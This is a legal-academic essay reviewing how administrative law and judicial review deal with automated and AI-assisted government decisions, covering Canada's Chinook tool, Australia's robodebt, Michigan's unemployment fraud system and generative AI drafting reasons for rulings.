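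Applicants have tried to find out more about Chinook, an Excel-based tool that the immigration department developed in 2018 to cope with a growing number of applications. It arranges applicants' details in columns and gives officers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt. According to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, the department says that Chinook neither uses AI for decision-making nor recommends decisions.

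In the Federal Court case *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian, had applied for a permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators. An officer in Ankara refused him, partly because his plan forecast first-year profits of more than $540,000 without evidence of any clients. Haghshenas argued that the refusal was based on AI, specifically Chinook. Justice Brown attributed the decision to the officer and held that a court should judge whether it was reasonable, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used", and that any other approach would put process above substance.

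That objection is strange in judicial review, which exists partly to check how decisions are made. Brown's approach also works only if the record and the reasons show what influenced the officer. If software had put a weak point at the top of the screen and a strong one where the officer was likely to miss it, the reasons might still look sensible.

The applicants in the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024) brought much more evidence. Fatemah Mehrara, also from Iran, wanted to take a master's degree in management in Canada and bring her son. An officer refused both applications and noted that Chinook had been used on the file. The applicants filed a 1,105-page affidavit from William Tao, an immigration lawyer who researches the software. They argued that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, and that the record was incomplete because the department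 did not keep some of the material Chinook produced. They also asked the court to stop presuming that officers in Chinook cases had considered all the evidence.

Justice Battista rejected all of this. He called the fettering argument speculative and held that the missing material was not relevant, because the real complaint was that the officer's reasons did not match the evidence. Daly's post on the case, *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* on Administrative Law Matters, goes through the missing items. Battista thought the officer's working notes showed only her thoughts, and that the spreadsheets rearranged information from elsewhere. He took the "risk indicators" in Chinook more seriously, because a separate tool that could mine data might help generate them. But none had been flagged on Mehrara's application, and the officer testified that she did not know what they were. Battista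 warned that systematically deleting Chinook material was not best practice and could cause the government trouble in a later case.

Mehrara won anyway, because the officer's reasons were poor. The officer thought that travelling with her son weakened her ties to Iran, but did not explain why, even though her spouse was staying there. The officer also saw no logical progression in her studies, although Mehrara had explained that the pandemic had halted her production business and that she needed management skills to build a new one. Battista could see these faults without knowing more about Chinook. Ordinary review may therefore catch some of the harm that software does, since ready-made reasons will often fit the evidence badly. If the officer had adapted the reasons to her evidence more carefully, Mehrara would probably have lost, whatever part Chinook had played.

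Daly says applicants are entitled to know "not much at all" about the use of AI, though he doubts that Chinook counts as AI. As he reads *Mehrara*, a department need not give a court further details unless its reasons indicate that it used such technology in a way that could make the decision unreasonable or unfair. He links this to deliberative secrecy, the rule that protects officials' internal deliberations unless there is some reason to suspect unlawfulness. An applicant therefore needs some evidence of a problem before they can obtain more evidence of it. This burden may be growing, as Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests that a 2025 case about Chinook could mark the start of a "clear evidence" standard.

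Daly concludes that judicial review is "not the optimal forum" for learning how government uses technology, and advises sceptics to turn to access-to-information requests and statutory reform. This gives legislation a larger role than it had in his 2023 article, where he accepted that legislatures could improve the law but stressed that fixed rules are badly suited to changing technology. In *Democracy Watch v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2026), which Daly argued as counsel, the Supreme Court of Canada held that Parliament cannot stop courts from reviewing whether public authorities acted lawfully. The ruling protects access to review but does not enlarge the record before the court.

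Even a successful challenge may achieve little. Daly returns here to the 2020 exam grades, which, as Sales (2023) explains in *Information Law and Automated Governance*, also depended on teachers' rankings of their pupils. Daly thinks that if a pupil had proved her grade unlawful, a court could only have declared it so, because quashing it would have brought her no practical benefit and no judge was likely to order a university to admit her. He may be too pessimistic about quashing, which can lead to a fresh decision, but the university term was only weeks away. Public protest worked faster than any court could have. Within days of the results, the authorities agreed to let pupils have the grades their teachers had estimated if these were higher.

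Protest on that scale is unlikely over one person's visa or benefit claim. Daly ends the 2023 article by proposing a specialised watchdog to help ensure that government uses technology lawfully and morally.

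## How have other scholars and judges received or contested these arguments?

Scholars and judges have engaged little with Daly's writing on automation. They argue over the same questions, mostly without mentioning him. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture with more than ninety footnotes, the UK Supreme Court judge Lord Sales (2025) cites Daly's co-author Joe Tomlinson but not Daly. McCann cites Daly twice, but neither citation concerns computers. One is on the good faith that front-line officials owe to the law, and the other is for a list of the values behind administrative law.

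### Works close to Daly

Daly's 2023 chapter with Tomlinson and Jennifer Raso is bolder than his 2019 paper, which treated existing administrative law as a useful first step. The three compare digital technology to the growth of the welfare state and to privatisation, and warn that a change this large may call some foundations of the field into question. They discuss judicial review, official decision-making and systems of redress, with examples from several common law countries.

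They advise administrative lawyers to help design, control and maintain government systems, and to talk to the computer scientists, engineers and socio-legal researchers who have studied similar problems for longer. For example, before anyone programs a pension form, a lawyer could point out that it has no place for a claimant's disabled brother. This depends on departments letting lawyers take part. The chapter is meant as a provocation, and it raises more questions than it settles.

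Raso also sat on the committee for *Fair Process* (Tao, 2025), a master's thesis that follows Daly's work more closely than anything else discussed here. Tao names Daly among nine professors whose earlier work the thesis relies on heavily. Tao is also the immigration lawyer whose affidavit failed to persuade the judge in *Mehrara*, so the thesis is partly a reply from someone with a stake in the argument.

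Tao argues that courts do not understand how software has changed the way immigration cases are decided, and that this weakens their review of both fairness and reasonableness. Tao criticizes, for example, the "reasons first" approach in *Mehrara*, where the judge began with the officer's written reasons. Tao proposes adding procedural protections for automated decisions to Canada's immigration statute and developing a procedural code alongside it. A statutory duty to disclose would bind the department even if the applicant had no evidence of a problem. The code could hold the details that go out of date fastest, which partly answers Daly's objection that statutes are too rigid for changing technology.

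The thesis also relies on Michael Adler's six models of administrative justice, despite Daly's objection that Adler's additions to Mashaw's models concern agencies' internal management. Automated triage gives Tao's choice some support, because if software sorts thousands of files before an officer opens one, the agency's internal management largely determines how it treats each applicant.

### Does existing law suffice?

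The American scholar Cary Coglianese thinks that government use of machine learning "can comfortably fit within" conventional public law, a view he set out with David Lehr and which Huggins quotes in *Addressing Disconnection* (2021).

Coglianese compares algorithms to ordinary instruments. An inspector who fines a company for storing food too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but not explain how it works. An agency could defend an algorithm in the same way, by stating its type, its purpose and how its results compare with those of the existing process. American courts already defer to agencies on technical questions. Coglianese adds that much of administrative law exists to control officials' discretion, which software might do better. Among fifteen judges in one American social security office, approval rates for disability claims ranged from under 10% to over 90%. Coglianese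 worries more about a loss of empathy, and would rather give people a right to a human who listens than a right to a human decision.

The comparison with a thermometer works when somebody can check the reading, as an inspector can by putting a second thermometer in the cold store. But nobody can check whether a student who was refused a visa would have left Canada after her course. An agency could instead test its model against officials' past decisions, but the model could then pass by repeating their mistakes. The disagreement with Daly also comes partly from differences in national law. Coglianese writes about American law, which he says has never demanded exhaustive reasoning, while *Vavilov* requires Canadian judges to start from the reasons for the particular decision.

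Bello y Villarino (2023), in *A Tale of Two Automated States*, thinks the right legal response depends on what the software does. Where it replaces an official, he believes existing law needs only modest additions: a way to validate the system beforehand, guidance on when to adopt it, and a way for people to challenge its results. He can be less worried than Daly because he requires only that such software apply a policy accurately, and he holds whoever made the policy responsible for its fairness. Under Daly's second standard, an agency could apply a fair policy accurately and still treat people badly in the process.

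Bello y Villarino expects much more trouble from software that helps to design policy. Barcelona is developing a "digital twin", a data-based model of the city. According to press reports, the model predicted that a plan for blocks with limited traffic would hardly reduce air pollution, one of the plan's main aims. A court cannot compare such a prediction with what a competent official would have concluded, because no official could do the calculation. He suggests that courts should rely on these systems only after several years of accurate predictions in real use. A policymaker who then rejected a system's advice would have to give fuller reasons than the law now requires.

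Daly's examples concern decisions about particular people and businesses, so his account does not cover this kind of software. But that boundary may not last. Spain uses the VioGén system to estimate the risk that a victim of gender-based violence will suffer further violence. Bello y Villarino points out that the government could easily turn it into a tool for dividing police time and housing among all the victims.

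Huggins sees problems even when software only replaces officials. Programmers have to translate a statute into code, which has a narrower vocabulary than law. They also have to keep up with amendments, and between 2013 and 2017 the Australian Parliament amended its main social security statute about once a month. A mistake in the code can affect every case at once. Yet Australia's constitution prevents federal courts from giving advisory opinions, so no judge can correct the programmers' reading of the statute until the system has affected somebody's rights.

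Robodebt gives some support to both Coglianese and Huggins. Existing legal doctrines were enough to condemn the scheme, but the law needed some way to apply them sooner. The statute required the agency to use people's actual income in each fortnight, and the Federal Court noted in a November 2019 order that no probative material supported debts calculated from averages. But the scheme had begun in mid-2016, and it eventually raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people, according to figures in Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*.

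### Is discretion the real loss?

Coglianese regards discretion mostly as a source of error and inconsistency, while McCann regards it as something officials owe to the people they decide about. In McCann's view, nobody has a right to a particular outcome, but when a legislature confers discretion, each person is entitled to have an official exercise it in their case. An algorithm's results may be unpredictable, but McCann distinguishes unpredictability from judgement. It follows that a system with equal error rates for every group would still be open to criticism if it decided matters that called for discretion.

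McCann gives the example of Vancouver's dog licences, which a computer could issue without any loss because any owner who pays and provides the required information gets one. Deciding whether a dog has a known tendency to attack without provocation, by contrast, requires judgement. McCann's intermediate example is an animal shelter whose software recommends whether to approve an adoption. An employee reads the parts of the form that the software has highlighted, checks the rest for reasons to decide otherwise, finds none and follows the recommendation. McCann thinks this employee has exercised discretion. But an employee who skipped the form and clicked "approve" would leave much the same record.

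McCann considers officials' working conditions. Canadian courts have held that a tribunal may not force its members into meetings that pressure them to decide alike. McCann infers that an agency should not make a tool compulsory without the legislature's direction, and should worry if officials cannot meet their targets without it. Lawyers can investigate these conditions more easily than an official's state of mind, since targets and caseloads are usually written down.

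Carney reports a case in which software overrode officials' discretion. Cancelling a jobseeker's payments as a penalty had been mandatory in Australia. In April 2022 Parliament let officials choose whether to cancel them, but the department's automated system did not implement the change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised the department for taking ten months to pause the penalties after it recognised the problem.

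McCann also cites research that bears on Daly's suspicion that officers become stricter when software removes the easy files. Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that a risk-assessment algorithm could make people's estimates of risk more accurate but also make them more averse to risk and more inclined to decide against the person being assessed. This shows that software can change how strict people are, but it does not confirm Daly's suspicion about triage, because showing someone a risk score is different from taking away their easy files.

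Coglianese and McCann may both be right, but about different powers. A consistent system would be an improvement where a statute sets the criteria for a disability pension, because nobody intended the result to depend on which judge hears the claim. But when a statute requires an official to consider someone's whole situation, consistent decisions can mean that the official has stopped doing so.

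### Can courts do more than Daly expects?

Lord Sales thinks judges can adapt their procedures to automated decisions. British public bodies have a duty of candour, which requires them to explain the relevant facts to the court. Sales would apply this duty before the claim begins, because people need to know how a system works to show that they have an arguable case. He would also allow more expert evidence and extend the usual three-month time limit more readily. He suggests that if there are signs of a systemic problem, the public body should have to explain how the system operates and what results it produces beyond the individual case.

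Sales's approach differs sharply from *Mehrara*, where the judge dismissed a challenge about Chinook as speculative. But Sales still requires some sign of a problem before the burden shifts, so claimants would need some initial evidence, though less than before. He was also speaking in a lecture rather than deciding a case, and the British duty of candour does not automatically apply in Canada, where courts usually consider only what is in the record.

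Sales accepts other limits too. The UK Supreme Court held in 2021 that judges should not review government policies by asking whether they create an unacceptable risk of unfairness, partly because courts are poorly equipped to assess the statistics. Comparing refusal rates before and after triage would require that kind of assessment. Sales has suggested that courts could refer systemic questions to an expert commission on algorithms, which resembles Daly's proposed watchdog.

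Sales also mentions a duty to inquire, which Samiul Huq develops further. The duty comes from a 1976 dispute over schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, and the education secretary ordered it to go ahead with abolishing them. He thought the council had too little time to select pupils, especially as teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock said that a minister must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information to answer it, and this minister had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

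Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation must make reasonable inquiries about whether the system is suitable and reliable. This duty would cover many decisions that Article 22C leaves out because a person is meaningfully involved. It resembles the statutory duty that helped Jeffrey Ewert in Canada, but it is judge-made and applies to public authorities generally.

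The proposal suits opaque software unusually well because a judge can ask whether the department tested a model, on whom, and what the tests found, without understanding how the model works. But courts normally let the authority decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the information it had. The legal scholar Paul Craig wants closer scrutiny when AI threatens important interests. Huq replies that the present standard is flexible enough, because information about a system becomes more important as the official relies on it more. That may be true in principle, but a department could probably satisfy a lenient judge with a favourable report from its supplier. Even proof of good testing would not show a refused applicant why the system had scored her badly.

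### Should control move inside government?

Ng (2025), in *Technology and Public Law*, treats litigation as a last resort because it usually begins after the harm. One of her examples is a Michigan system that treated discrepancies in unemployment claims as evidence of fraud. It had an error rate of 93% and falsely accused more than 40,000 people between 2013 and 2015. The state charged them penalties of four times the alleged debt, plus interest, and 1,100 people filed for bankruptcy. The agency agreed in 2017 to stop using the automated functions without human review, and a class action settled for $20 million in 2023.

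Ng wants agencies to audit and monitor their own systems under central guidelines, with outside oversight from parliamentary committees, ombudsmen and auditors. The system's error rate was so high that checking even a small sample of accusations would have revealed the problem. But the agency had a reason not to check, because the system collected more than $60 million in four years.

Carney has similar doubts about preventive measures in welfare. Governments start these projects, often to save money, and control much of the public discussion. Consultation can easily become a way of getting approval for a plan ministers have already chosen. Benefit recipients would have real influence only if they could help decide whether to automate at all, and could change the system later. Carney thinks public hearings before an independent body, as for a building project, would probably give enough protection,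 but that cost, delay and politics have kept them from being a serious option. Legislation does not guarantee internal control either. The department that kept cancelling jobseekers' payments also failed for more than three years to introduce a digital protection framework required by statute.

Carney also objects to rules that become stricter as the estimated risk rises, which is how Canada's directive works. Australia's benefits agency miscalculated payments when people's earnings fell across two payment periods. Each mistake might be small, but at least 100,000 payments were wrong and the errors built up over long periods. An assessor looking at one fortnight might have called the risk low. A questionnaire that gave enough weight to scale and duration would meet part of this objection, but not Carney's other point that officials may underestimate how much a small debt, or an accusation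 of cheating, hurts a poor person.

Carney proposes a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints. This is close to Daly's watchdog, but Carney is clearer that the regulator must be able to compel departments to act. Ng's outside checks are weaker on this point. Carney describes an almost total breakdown of tribunals, ombudsman offices and other checks during robodebt, so adding another body that can only recommend changes might achieve little.

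### Reasons written by machines

Daly developed his account around predictive software. A risk score comes without reasons, so a court that requires them has an obvious objection to it. Generative AI, however, composes text and can produce any number of reasons on request.

Pasquale's *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google service in appeals over unemployment benefits. The software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then write an analysis and recommend a ruling. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and could sign it if they agreed. If they disagreed, they would have to revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. This gives referees a reason to agree with the software even if they have no automation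 bias. Experts also warned that a court might be unable to correct a factual mistake, because Nevada's courts cannot substitute their own judgement for the referee's.

*Mehrara* shows what this could do to judicial review. A language model could easily have mentioned the evidence that the officer left out of the reasons and explained, in fluent prose, why it was not enough. The faults that won the case would then have disappeared from the reasons, even if the officer had given the application no more thought.

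Pasquale answers that officials cannot delegate the duty to think about a case. In *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case from 1995, a minister had to consider representations about land that Aboriginal women regarded as sacred, but he relied on a summary. The court held that he had to "apply his own mind to the issues", which meant knowing what was in the representations. By that standard, a referee who reads only the software's analysis has not considered the appeal. Pasquale admits that it may be very hard to prove afterwards what an official thought about. Records of working time might help, since no one can read a long hearing transcript in five minutes.

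Language models also make one of Sales's suggestions riskier. He thinks courts should be somewhat more willing to accept reasons that a public body supplies after an automated decision, because many systems cannot produce them at the time. He adds that judges should be careful if the responsible official cannot personally explain the result. But a department could now use a language model to write a plausible justification for any score, long after the decision, and the official could learn it before giving evidence.

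Pressure to use these tools is likely to grow. Boughey (2026), in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that language models have drastically increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies. These bodies now have an obvious motive to let software draft their replies.

Daly's definition of artificial administration covers machine-written reasons, because they displace the official who would have written them. His standards are harder to apply to such reasons, because a well-written draft is intelligible and looks like a justification even if it reveals nothing about how anyone reached the decision. His work on fettering is more useful here, since it requires an official who understands the technology and has the authority to depart from it. A judge could test that by asking the referee to explain the ruling without the draft. But deliberative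 secrecy would probably prevent the question unless the applicant already had grounds for suspicion, and polished reasons give the applicant fewer grounds.
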